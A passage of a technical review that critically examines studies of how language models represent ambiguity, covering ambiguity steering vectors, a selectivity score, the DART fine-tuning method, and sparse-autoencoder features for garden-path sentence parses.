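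Anything that both rewrites have in common also remains after the averaging. The rewrites in AmbiEnt are on average 2.36 words longer than the ambiguous sentences, and of the eight in the table, seven are longer and none is shorter. The prompt may also encourage the model to use length. Its eight examples form four pairs, such as "We reached the bank" and "We reached the river bank", and in three pairs the clear sentence is one word longer. Recording from a single token avoids the averaging problem in the work on single coordinates, but a model can also represent length or formality at one token.

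The model is also about to answer "Yes" or "No" at the recorded token. If it usually answers correctly, the difference in means will contain whatever prepares it to say "Yes", and adding that to any input would make "Yes" more likely. Nikas and colleagues defined a selectivity score to judge whether a direction does more than make "Yes" more likely on any input.

### The selectivity score

The score starts from the log-odds that the model calls sentence x ambiguous:

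s(x) = log [P("Yes" | x) / P("No" | x)]

The next step compares the log-odds after adding the direction v at strength α with the log-odds after subtracting it:

Δ(x) = s(x, steered by +αv) − s(x, steered by −αv)

Selectivity is the average Δ for ambiguous sentences minus the average Δ for clear ones. The example below uses invented numbers for one sentence of each type.

| Sentence | P("Yes"), steered up | P("Yes"), steered down | Log-odds up | Log-odds down | Δ |
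|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Clear | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −2.20 | 0.81 |

Selectivity is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, because steering moves the judgement of the ambiguous sentence much further.

Probabilities would be misleading here. A vector that merely favours "Yes", adding 1 to the log-odds of "Yes" for every sentence, would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.05 only to 0.13, so it would seem to act mainly on the sentence that started at 0.50. In log-odds the two changes are equal, so the vector correctly gets a selectivity of zero.

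However, a good ambiguity signal could also score zero. Suppose that the later layers turn the vector h into log-odds by computing u · h + b, for some fixed u and b. Steering up instead of down then changes the log-odds by 2α(u · v) for every sentence, ambiguous or clear, even if v is the signal the model uses to answer. The score can be positive only if the effect of v depends on the sentence. For example, v might make the model give more weight to alternative readings when it has found some. In that case, v would control how sensitive the model is to ambiguity without recording whether a sentence is ambiguous.

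### Which layers are most selective

Nikas and colleagues computed the score for seven instruction-tuned models. Averaged over the four kinds of ambiguity and several steering strengths, selectivity peaked in the early-to-middle layers of every model. The exact peak varied with the model and the token, but the middle layers scored well throughout. They take this to mean that models represent ambiguity most cleanly in relatively early layers. Park and Kim's *Where do LLMs Encode the Knowledge to Assess the Ambiguity?* likewise proposes a detector for ambiguous questions that uses an intermediate layer.

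The score would also tend to peak before the final layers anyway. A change in the last layer reaches the output through an almost linear calculation, so it shifts the log-odds of all sentences by similar amounts and gets a low score. A change in an earlier layer can interact with information about the particular sentence. The curves therefore show where steering is most selective, which need not be where the model first computes that a sentence is ambiguous or where it represents this most clearly.

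The published curves average over the kinds of ambiguity, so they do not show whether, for example, the lexical direction is more selective than the syntactic one. That comparison would be uncertain anyway, because there are only 19 syntactic validation pairs, and most sentences appear twice, which leaves fewer than 19 distinct sentences.

### Do the four kinds share a direction?

Any four sets of sentences will give different vectors, if only because of noise, so computing four directions does not mean that the model has four distinct ones. Nikas and colleagues do not report how similar the vectors are. Cosine similarity is the obvious measure, but using it would need care.

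An invented example shows why. Suppose that two kinds have exactly the same true direction, of length 1, and that the difference within each single pair adds independent noise with a squared length of 100. Averaging over n pairs reduces this to 100/n, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the cosine between two estimates is then close to

1 / √[(1 + 100/n₁)(1 + 100/n₂)]

With 497 pragmatic and 76 syntactic pairs, this gives a cosine of 0.60, even though the true directions are identical. Two vectors estimated from separate halves of the syntactic set would have a cosine of 0.28. Researchers could use such split halves to estimate how much of the difference between kinds of ambiguity is noise.

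A high cosine similarity would also be hard to interpret, because all four vectors come from the same prompt and the same sort of rewrite, and so could share a component for "Yes" or for brevity. Steering with each vector on the other kinds of ambiguity would be more informative. If the syntactic vector changed judgements of lexically ambiguous sentences as selectively as the lexical vector did, and the same held for the other combinations, the four vectors would be largely interchangeable.

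The later experiments contain some indirect evidence for this. Nikas and colleagues tested whether steering the models as they answered questions improved their confidence estimates. They tried each of the four vectors and their average, then kept whichever worked best on validation data. They took confidence either from the probabilities the model assigned to its answer or from a confidence score it generated. The best vectors for Llama 3.3 70B are listed below.

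| Questions | Confidence from probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | scopal | pragmatic |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | lexical | pragmatic |
| AmbigQA (questions with several possible answers) | syntactic | pragmatic |

There is no apparent reason why the scopal vector should work best on exam questions, or why the syntactic vector should work best on AmbigQA, where many questions simply lack a detail. The vectors seem to have similar effects, with small differences determining which works best. The pragmatic vector works best three times, a more consistent result, but it comes from the most pairs and should contain the least noise, so its results need not reflect anything about pragmatics.

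A steered answer about the Dalai Lama is also hard to reconcile with a specifically syntactic direction. The question was when the current Dalai Lama was born, and the prompt included an instruction to mention any ambiguity. Unsteered, the model identified the fourteenth Dalai Lama and answered 1935, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With the syntactic vector added, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 4 and added that different people have held the title. That addition concerns whom a phrase refers to, not the grammar of the question. The steered output also included a nonexistent fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, a year taken from the other answer options. So the vector led the model to produce an alternative where there was no good one.

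In another published example, the model explained the sentence "Maria spilled the beans". The unsteered model already described both the literal and the figurative meaning, so adding an ambiguity vector could improve little. Subtracting the vector removed the literal meaning but also produced odd phrases such as "unhiding information". Two chosen examples can't establish much, but they are compatible with a general tendency to consider alternatives and don't show sensitivity to one particular kind of ambiguity.

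### DART

DART is a fine-tuning method that penalises changes in a model's activations except along the ambiguity directions. It uses LoRA to train small additional matrices in the attention heads while leaving the original weights unchanged.

Let V be a matrix whose columns are the four directions at the most selective layer, each scaled to length 1. Their span is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding multiples of the four, and the matrix

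P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

projects any vector onto it. For training question i, let h₀ᵢ be the original model's residual-stream vector at this layer and hᵢ the fine-tuned model's. Let λᵢ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the correct answer, and CEᵢ the usual penalty, −log λᵢ. The loss is

(1 − λᵢ) CEᵢ + λᵢ ‖(I − P)(hᵢ − h₀ᵢ)‖²

The second term measures the part of the change that lies outside the span. In a two-dimensional example with the single direction (1, 0), a change of (3, 0) has no penalty, while a change of (3, 4) has an outside part of (0, 4) and a penalty of 16. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1, the loss for the second change is 0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.7. If the probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. On questions that the model already gets right, the loss therefore rewards greater confidence only slightly and heavily penalizes changes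 to the activations outside the permitted directions.

Success with DART would not show that the four kinds of ambiguity have distinct directions. The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) span the whole plane even though they are nearly parallel. Similarly, if the four ambiguity vectors were one shared direction plus noise, DART would still allow changes in four dimensions, three of them mostly noise.

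### Results on AmbigQA

Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 5,000 AmbigQA questions and tested it on another 5,036. They measured calibration with smECE, a smoothed version of the average gap between confidence and accuracy; lower scores are better. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence scores are for deciding whether to rely on an answer, relative to an ideal decision-maker. Higher scores are better. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

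| Method | smECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA without the DART penalty | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with a random subspace | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with the ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

The unmodified model was very overconfident. Only 42.6% of its answers matched a correct answer exactly, so a calibration error of 0.543 implies an average confidence of roughly 0.97, if it was overconfident throughout. Nikas and colleagues computed confidence on AmbigQA as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which explains part of the overconfidence. Suppose the model gives a name's first token a probability of 0.4 and each of its four remaining tokens a probability of 1, because the beginning of the name determines the rest. The whole answer has a probability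 of 0.4, but the geometric mean is 0.4^(1/5) = 0.83.

Ordinary LoRA removed most of the error, probably because of the training targets. Each interpretation of an ambiguous question had its own target answer, and these answers were weighted equally. With two interpretations, the standard loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability of one half. LoRA training can therefore teach a model to be less confident on ambiguous questions without anyone first locating a representation of ambiguity.

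### What the random subspace leaves to explain

DART with the ambiguity directions reduced smECE by 0.453, and DART with a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it by 0.407, or 90% as much. The ambiguity directions therefore account for at most the remaining 0.046, which is still a third of the error left with the random subspace. Random DART also did slightly worse than LoRA, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain DART's advantage in this test.

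On AUC-EURO, the ambiguity directions made almost no difference, scoring 0.778 against 0.774 for the random subspace and 0.777 for LoRA. A model's calibration error can fall because its confidence drops on every answer, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If DART's further gain in calibration came from detecting which questions were ambiguous, its confidence scores should also have become more useful for decisions. DART also had a lower F1 than either alternative, so its better calibration came with somewhat worse answers.

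Nikas and colleagues found that DART had lower calibration error and higher AUC-EURO than the average of 20 random subspaces on all three sets of questions, not just AmbigQA. This held whether they took confidence from the model's probabilities or from the numerical ratings in its output. This consistency is the best evidence that the four directions have some relevant property that random ones lack.

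MMLU consists of exam questions, and most of the uncertainty about an exam question concerns its answer, not its meaning. If the ambiguity directions help there, they may represent general uncertainty or difficulty rather than ambiguity. They may also help because the later layers are likely to respond to directions that capture differences between real groups of sentences, and rarely respond to random directions.

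The steering results leave the same possibility open. Steering along a sentiment direction had only minimal effects on calibration, which suggests that not every meaningful direction improves it. But the ambiguity vectors did not consistently outperform 20 random directions across the question sets and both ways of measuring confidence. Standard methods that rescale a model's confidence after it has answered, without changing its activations, also reduced calibration error substantially. After Nikas and colleagues applied such methods, steering still improved AUC-EURO in only one of the seven models, Llama 3.3 70B.

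Nikas and colleagues say that any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary, and acknowledge that they did not contrast ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) try to separate ambiguity in the input from other uncertainty to predict which answers are wrong. Researchers could make a similar separation within DART by taking four directions from pairs of hard and easy questions, all with one reading, and training with the span of those directions instead. If these directions did as well as the ambiguity directions on AmbigQA, the remaining 0.046 would be no evidence that the model represents ambiguity. If they did no better than random directions, the case for the ambiguity directions would be much stronger.

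## Features for competing readings of garden-path sentences

Psycholinguists have debated for decades whether a person reading an ambiguous sentence holds one parse (a grammatical structure for the words so far) in mind or several. They often study this with garden-path sentences, whose beginning suggests one parse and whose continuation requires another. In "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the senate", most people first take the bill to be what the politician signed, then slow down at "was", which shows that "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. This slowdown, called the garden-path effect, doesn't settle the debate by itself, because readers could be taking time either to build a second parse or to switch to a less likely one they already had in mind.

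Hanna and Mueller found sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in a language model that correspond to each parse of garden-path sentences. Changing these features reversed the parse that the model preferred, which is good evidence that the features affect how the model parses the sentences. The evidence that features for both parses are active at once is weaker, because it consists mostly of averages over sentences.

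### What a model's predictions reveal

Earlier researchers used only the models' predictions. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model assigns to a word. They tested three LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, and a fourth network that builds explicit parses. All four had higher surprisal at "took off" in "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle" than when a comma followed "scratched". In the two LSTMs with large training sets, the effect was smaller when "struggled", which can't take an object, replaced "scratched", so those two had learned something about which verbs take objects.

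Surprisal also gives a rough estimate of how much weight a model puts on the correct parse. Suppose that the disambiguating word is possible only under a parse with weight w, and that a cue such as the comma raises this weight to 1. Without the cue, the word's probability is w times as large, so its surprisal is higher by

−log₂ w

For one LSTM, the surprisal of "tripped" was 3.6 bits higher in "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" than in the same sentence with "who was" before "brought". On these assumptions, the model gave the correct parse a weight of about 0.08.

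Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, used sampling to estimate how much weight language models give each reading. They had GPT-2 (a transformer) and an LSTM complete each ambiguous beginning 100 times, then classified the completions with an automatic parser.

| Ambiguous beginning | Less likely reading | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employees understood the contract… | "the contract" is the subject of a new clause | 27% | 19% |
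| Even though the band left the party… | "the party" is the subject of a new clause | 3% | 4% |
| Mary thinks that the pants suit… | "suit" is a verb | about 40% | about 40% |

These are averages over the beginnings of each type, and individual beginnings varied widely in the first and third types. For the first type, the garden-path effect in GPT-2's surprisal tended to be smaller when the model produced the less likely reading more often in sampling (a rank correlation of −0.70).

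Aina and Linzen conclude that the models consider several parses at the same time. Their samples show multiple parses only in the models' output, but by Hanna and Mueller's definition, a model considers both parses at once only if internal features for both are active.

The size of a language model's garden-path effect doesn't show how many parses it keeps either. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested whether language models show smaller effects than people because they keep more parses available. In one construction, people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the disambiguating words, while GPT-2's surprisal rises by about 4 bits, which predicts a slowdown of only 8 milliseconds at roughly 2 milliseconds per bit. The researchers used networks that predict words from explicit parses, and varied the number of parses kept at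 each word from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer parses increased the predicted effects, but they remained far below the human ones, even when the researchers removed every parse consistent with the correct reading. A small garden-path effect in a language model is therefore weak evidence that it keeps more parses than a person does.

### Finding features for each parse

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 sentences from a psycholinguistic dataset, 24 for each of three structures. They cut each sentence off before the disambiguating word and wrote two unambiguous versions of it by changing the verb. The table shows the two structures whose features they analysed in detail. In both, the final noun can be the object of the verb (the object reading) or the subject of a new clause (the subject reading).

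| | NP/Z | NP/S |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous beginning | After the politician signed the bill | The guitarist knew the song |
| Next token for the object reading | a comma | a full stop |
| Next token for the subject reading | "was" | "was" |
| Verb that forces the object reading | rejected | wrote |
| Verb that forces the subject reading | arrived | said |

The names NP/Z and NP/S describe what may follow the verb. In NP/Z it is a noun phrase or nothing ("zero"), and in NP/S it is a noun phrase or a sentence. The main analysis excludes the third structure, as in "The woman brought the mail", because the chosen next tokens had low probabilities.

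The study tested Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2b (about two billion). Both models handled the unambiguous versions correctly, giving "was" more probability when the verb forced the subject reading and less when it forced the object reading. For the ambiguous beginnings, both models' probabilities favored the object reading in NP/Z and the subject reading in NP/S.

The NP/S preference is the opposite of what Aina and Linzen found in GPT-2. The models and sentences differ, but comparing only two tokens could also produce the reversal. Suppose the object reading has a weight of 0.73 and continues with a full stop 5% of the time, because it can also continue with "well" or "by heart". Suppose the subject reading has a weight of 0.27 and continues with "was" 20% of the time. The full stop then has a probability of 0.037 and "was" has 0.054, so the less likely reading appears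 more likely. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge this limitation and explain that adding up every continuation isn't feasible.

Hanna and Mueller looked for the features responsible for the preference by estimating the effect of setting each one to zero. They used the more accurate form of attribution patching, which averages the derivative over several steps, and kept the features with an estimated effect above 0.1. These features and the connections between them form a circuit, a part of the model that should account for the behaviour. In Pythia, the circuits contained 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. Hanna and Mueller examined each feature by hand because they found that language models describe syntactic features poorly.

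Most of the features simply detect one word. One activates only on "the", which should be neutral between the readings, yet it still affects the output. Some features have no clear interpretation. In the upper layers, however, many depend on grammatical structure:

| Feature of Pythia-70m | What activates it | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, number 835 | subjects of clauses that complete a verb | subject reading |
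| Layer 4, number 8505 | objects, and nouns after prepositions | object reading |
| Layer 4, number 14907 | words that could end a subordinate clause | object reading at "bill", subject reading at "signed" |

These features respond to more than particular words, since "song" can be an object in one sentence and a subject in another. If the clause-end feature is active at "signed", that shows only that the clause could end there, because the model has not yet processed "the bill". Two words later, the model could represent only the object reading. Evidence that it represents both readings of "the bill" has to come from "bill" or a later token.

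### Reversing the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller then changed groups of features while Pythia processed the ambiguous beginnings. In NP/Z sentences, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at the final noun. They also set the clause-end features to 2.0 at the verb and 0 at the noun. The more likely next token changed from the comma to "was". In NP/S sentences, they turned on the object features and turned off both the subject features and the features for verbs that introduce a clause. The more likely next token changed from "was" to the full stop.

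Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no such effect. The interventions also worked on a larger benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each structure, although Hanna and Mueller had found the features with just 24. The features are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of a few sentences.

Randomly chosen features, like random steering vectors, are a weak control. A stronger control would use features that are active at the same noun but unrelated to its grammatical role, such as features for its topic.

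The result for Gemma on NP/S sentences is also not a clear reversal. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but both were unlikely. Hanna and Mueller suggest that other continuations had probably become more likely than either. The intervention may therefore have disrupted the model's processing of the sentence as well as changing its parse.

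These interventions raised one group of features and removed the other in the same run, so they show that the features can determine which reading the model prefers, but not that the less likely reading normally has any influence. A more specific test would remove only the subject features in "After the politician signed the bill" and leave the object features unchanged. If the probability of "was" fell, the subject features would have been supporting the less likely reading. The attribution estimates suggest that it would fall, because the circuit includes only features whose removal was estimated to change the model's preference, and it includes features for both readings. But these estimates can be wrong, and an effect averaged over 24 sentences may not occur in each one.

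### Whether both readings are active at once

Under Hanna and Mueller's definition, a model considers both readings of these sentences if, for example, subject and object features are both active at the final noun. They ran the ambiguous beginnings through Pythia and recorded the interpretable features from layers 3 to 5. The features for each reading had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and in both structures, more than half of each reading's features were active. They conclude that the model explicitly represents both readings.

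Positive averages for both groups could also come from a model that settles on a single reading of each sentence. The shares above one half are more informative. For sentence i, let aᵢ be the share of object-reading features that are active and bᵢ the share of subject-reading features. If only one group is active, aᵢ + bᵢ is at most 1. If both are, it is at most 2. Let A and B be the averages over all sentences, and q the proportion of sentences with activity in both groups. Then

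A + B ≤ (1 − q) · 1 + q · 2 = 1 + q, so q ≥ A + B − 1

If A and B are both above one half, q must be above zero, so at least one sentence activates features for both readings, but there may be only a few such sentences. Suppose that 11 of the 24 sentences activate only object features, 11 activate only subject features, and 2 activate both. If every feature in a group is active whenever the model represents its reading, both averages are 13/24, or 54%, even though the model represents only one reading in 22 of the 24 sentences.

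The actual overlap is probably larger, because SAE features rarely all activate together. If at most 70% of a group's features are active on any one sentence, each group must be active on more than 71% of the sentences to average above 50%, so both must be active on more than 42%. Hanna and Mueller could measure the overlap directly by counting the sentences in which at least one subject feature and one object feature are active at the final noun. This count would also exclude overlap between different tokens, such as a clause-end feature at "signed" and an object feature at "bill".

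The clear versions would provide another control. If the subject features are just as active after "After the politician rejected the bill", where "the bill" has to be the object, their activity doesn't show that the model represents the subject reading. They might be active only because "bill" is often a subject. Hanna and Mueller compared output probabilities on the clear versions but report feature activity only for the ambiguous ones.

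### What the parse probe adds

They also used a probe for incremental parses, which Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues introduced in 2022. It takes the residual-stream vectors h₁ and h₂ of two words from the same layer and gives a probability to each possible parsing action a:

P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ)

The MLP is a small neural network in the probe, and the probe learns a vector eₐ and a number bₐ for each action. Two of the actions link the words, one in each direction. The third leaves them unlinked and moves on to the next word. The probe was trained on newspaper sentences with hand-annotated parses. Hanna and Mueller applied it to the verb and the final noun. A link that makes "bill" depend on "signed" corresponds to the object reading, and the absence of a link corresponds to the subject reading.

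The probe favoured the object reading in NP/Z and the subject reading in NP/S, matching the model's predictions. It gave moderate probability to both readings at every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller take this as further evidence that the model represents both readings.

The probe gives every action a probability above zero by construction, so the test is whether the alternative becomes much less likely when the sentence rules it out. On the unambiguous versions, the probe generally gave the correct reading a higher probability but usually still gave some to the impossible one. It did worst on NP/Z sentences with verbs like "arrived", which read strangely without a comma. Some of the probability on the second reading therefore reflects the probe's own uncertainty. The action for the subject reading is also ambiguous, because this kind of parser links a phrase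 only once it is complete. Leaving "knew" and "song" unlinked is correct even under the object reading if the next words are "about Paris".

The probe is more useful as a check on the features. Hanna and Mueller used attribution patching to find which SAE features affected the probe's decision, and compared the top ones with the same number of features from the circuit. In layers 3 and 4, which contain the syntactic features, 35–45% of the circuit's features were also important to the probe, versus almost none expected by chance. The probe was trained on parsed newspaper text and the circuit came from next-word probabilities, so this agreement makes it more likely that the features carry grammatical information.

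### How much of the mechanism the circuits capture

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces alone. Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the two continuations before it turns the scores into probabilities. Hanna and Mueller computed

F = average of [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

over the sentences, where "nothing" means that every feature is zero. A circuit that reproduces the full model has a faithfulness of 1. In Pythia, the NP/S circuit scored 0.20 and the NP/Z circuit 3.48. Gemma's circuits, with 179 and 182 features, scored 0.07 and 0.23. These scores include some help, since Hanna and Mueller gave every circuit all the features from the earliest layers, which mostly detect words.

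A circuit with a score of 0.20 produces a fifth of the full effect, while one with a score of 3.48 produces 3.48 times the full effect. A circuit can overshoot like this if it leaves out features that oppose the ones it contains. For example, if one group of features moves m by 7 towards the subject reading and another moves it by 5 the other way, the net change is 2, so a circuit containing only the first group would produce 7/2 = 3.5 times the full effect. Hanna and Mueller similarly suggest that the NP/Z circuit probably lacks many important features for the object reading.

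The formula may also exaggerate the problem, because it averages ratios. If the full model's effect on one sentence is nearly zero, dividing by it can give a huge number. If 23 sentences scored 1 and one scored 60, the average would be 3.46. The scores for individual sentences would show whether something like this happened.

In either case, the circuits do not explain why the models prefer the readings they do. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand. The missing features also affect the claim about two readings, because "more than half" refers only to the features in the circuit that Hanna and Mueller could interpret. If many object-reading features are missing, the share of all such features that are active could be higher or lower. The interventions don't depend on a complete circuit, so they are still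 evidence that certain subject and object features influence the output.

### After the sentence has been resolved

People often retain part of the first reading after they finish a garden-path sentence. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, many still answer "yes" to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Psycholinguists disagree about whether people repair the first parse or reanalyse the sentence from scratch. Hanna and Mueller looked for an equivalent in language models by asking two such questions about each sentence, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no".

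Pythia scored 50%, no better than guessing, and often gave the same answer to everything. Gemma answered 83.3% correctly for NP/S and 70.9% for NP/Z (about 40 and 34 out of 48). Hanna and Mueller then found the features that affected Gemma's answers and compared them with its earlier circuits. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number appearing in either circuit. It was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z, which is a single shared feature if the question-answering circuit has a few hundred features.

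The features that mattered most for Gemma's answers were unrelated to parses. Many favoured "yes" or "no" in general, including one type that activates on phrases like "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that when Gemma answers, it neither repairs its earlier parse nor builds a new one, as a person reanalysing the sentence would.

The low overlap may partly come from how they measured importance. They looked for features that changed the probability of "yes" relative to "no". A feature for the correct reading should raise "yes" for "Did the boy smile?" and lower it for "Did the boy feed the chicken?" If they averaged the effects over both questions, these changes would cancel, leaving mostly features that favour one answer whatever the sentence.

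Removing features gives better evidence, since a feature for the correct reading should help with both questions. When Hanna and Mueller removed the ten strongest features for either reading from the NP/Z circuit, Gemma's score on NP/Z questions changed by at most one question out of 48. The same test for NP/S did not change the score at all. This supports their conclusion, although the model could have relied on other features with the same information.

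Some traces of the first parse persist in what models write next. Aina and Linzen had GPT-2 complete sentences whose beginnings included the disambiguating verb, such as "As the couple danced the tango began". About 25% of the completions mixed the two parses, as in "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned". When they added a comma after "danced", almost none did.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied this persistence in 24 models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model first processed a sentence such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the beginning of another. Ding measured how strongly the model then preferred the object reading of the new sentence:

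L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A missing comma in the first sentence could make the model expect another, whatever parse it had used. Ding therefore compared four versions of the first sentence, with "hunted" or "slept" and with or without a comma:

residue = (L_hunted − L_slept) − (L_hunted, − L_slept,)

The commas in the second bracket mark the versions with a comma after the verb. Only the version with "hunted" and no comma should first suggest that the deer is the object, so the residue measures the effect of that abandoned parse. Across 22 models, the residue averaged 0.72 in natural log units, enough to double the odds of the object reading. That was 76% of the effect of "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer is the object.

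Replacing "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object, showed that expecting an object after "hunted" was not enough to explain most of the effect. About two thirds of the remaining effect depended on having a noun phrase that could be the object.

Ding used activation patching to find where the residue came from. In models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, replacing the activations at "the deer" removed almost all of it. The model computes those activations before it processes "ran" and cannot revise them afterwards, so they still carry the object parse when it processes the next sentence. Activations after "ran" carry the corrected parse. One context can therefore contain both parses at different tokens, which differs from holding both at the final noun.

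This result is compatible with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma hardly used its earlier parse features when answering questions, because a model could use its parse of an earlier sentence to choose the structure of a new one but not to answer a question about the earlier one. Ding's experiments used no SAE features and examined a different effect, so they don't replicate the feature analysis in larger models. But they do show that information about an object reading affects later output in models about a thousand times the size of Pythia-70m.

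### Representing an ambiguity and recognising it

Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity, by having features for several readings, and recognising it. A model recognises an ambiguity if some mechanism marks the readings as alternatives or selects between them. They claim only that their models represent ambiguities, and leave recognition to later research. The distinction matters because people use ambiguity for humour and politeness. To understand a pun as a joke, for example, a reader must have both meanings available and notice that there are two.

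Their method would probably miss a feature for recognising ambiguity, because it looks for features that make one reading's continuation more likely than the other's. A feature that activated on "signed the bill" simply because the phrase has two parses should have almost no effect on the difference in likelihood between "was" and the comma. The search would therefore discard it, however important it was for other tasks.

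Researchers could use the three versions of each sentence to look for recognition. They could search for features that are active at "bill" after "signed" but not after "rejected" or "arrived", and then test the same features on NP/S sentences. The versions have equal numbers of tokens, so length would not be a problem. However, "After the politician arrived the bill" looks like an error without a comma. A feature that responded to normal sentences would therefore separate "signed" from "arrived", but not from "rejected", so both comparisons are necessary.

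Detecting a mechanism that decides between readings would require a different test. If subject features suppress object features in a later layer, for example, turning up the subject features should reduce the object features' activity, as well as making "was" more likely. Hanna and Mueller identified connections between features but did not test whether any of those connections worked this way.

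### Codes that take account of earlier words

An SAE processes each token's activations separately, although a parse is a relation between words. In *Priors in Time* (2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues argue that this makes SAEs badly suited to garden-path sentences. Their alternative, a Temporal Feature Analyzer, splits the activation at token t into two parts:

xₜ = D zₚ + D zₙ

Here D is a set of learned feature directions, and zₚ and zₙ are codes that list how strongly each feature is active. The predictable code, zₚ, is a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. The novel code, zₙ, comes from applying an ordinary SAE to what the predictable part leaves unexplained. Lubana and colleagues trained both this method and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2b.

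For the garden-path test, they had GPT-5 generate 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb and "the old" means old people. They also made 50 clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, then compared the averages by cosine similarity. If the codes reflect the ambiguity, they reasoned, the similarity between subject and verb should be about the same in both kinds of sentence, while the verb should be much more similar to the object than to the subject.

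The predictable code gave nearly the same similarities for garden-path sentences and clear ones, whereas the similarities from the SAE codes and the novel code changed considerably. When Lubana and colleagues grouped the words of a sentence by similarity, the predictable code linked "man" with "the boat", as the correct parse requires, but the SAE codes grouped words according to the misleading parse. They conclude that their method parses garden-path sentences correctly and that SAEs do not.

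A code that contained no grammar could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that the predictable code is an average of the codes for all earlier words, and that those codes are perpendicular to one another. The averages for "man" and "the boat" then share more earlier words than those for "the old" and "man", so the cosine similarity is 0.79 between verb and object and 0.71 between subject and verb. The numbers are the same for "The sailors man the boat", because its phrases have the same lengths in words. Such an average would therefore place the verb closer to the object than to the subject whether or not the sentence was ambiguous. The measured similarities could still contain more than this, but showing it would require comparing them with such an average.

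"The old man the boat carried was asleep" is also grammatical, with "man" as a noun and "the boat" as the subject of "carried". It starts with the same five words as "The old man the boat", so a left-to-right model must have the same activations and codes for those words in both sentences. A code that links "man" and "the boat" as verb and object is therefore correct only for the shorter sentence. After these five words, a code can at most express which parse is more likely, or that both are possible.

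The poor result for SAE codes is compatible with Hanna and Mueller's findings about individual features. They found that most of the features in their circuits detect words, and similarity over a whole code may depend mainly on such features. A few subject and object features could represent the parse without much effect on that similarity. Researchers could compare the two methods more directly by intervening on the predictable code at "man" to see whether this changes the probability that the model continues with "the boat". Lubana and colleagues did not try this on their garden-path sentences.

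## How models separate the meanings of one word

"Lamb" can mean an animal or its meat, and in "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" indicates the meat. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that carry this kind of cue to the noun. In a very small model, they found two heads whose ablation made the model clearly worse at separating meanings. In a model about thirty times as large, ablating the best candidates made almost no difference.

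Such heads help a model resolve ambiguity, which is different from detecting it. A head that moves information from "marinated" to "lamb" may do the same for "marinated pork", even though "pork" has no second meaning to exclude. There is much less evidence that models have an internal signal that a word's meaning is still unresolved.

### One starting vector, several later ones

A transformer looks up a fixed starting vector for each token, so "lamb" begins with the same vector in every sentence, whatever its meaning. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) gives the example of "rock", whose starting vector seems to lie halfway between geological and musical terms. The layers then add information from the surrounding words.

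A toy model with two coordinates illustrates how attention separates the meanings of "lamb". The first coordinate stands for the animal, the second stands for the meat, and "lamb" starts at (1, 1). One attention head gives the adjective before "lamb" a weight of a. It adds a × (1, −1) to the vector for "lamb" after "friendly" and a × (−1, 1) after "marinated". If a is 0.8, "lamb" ends up at (1.8, 0.2) in "friendly lamb" and at (0.2, 1.8) in "marinated lamb".

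Researchers usually measure the separation by cosine distance:

d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

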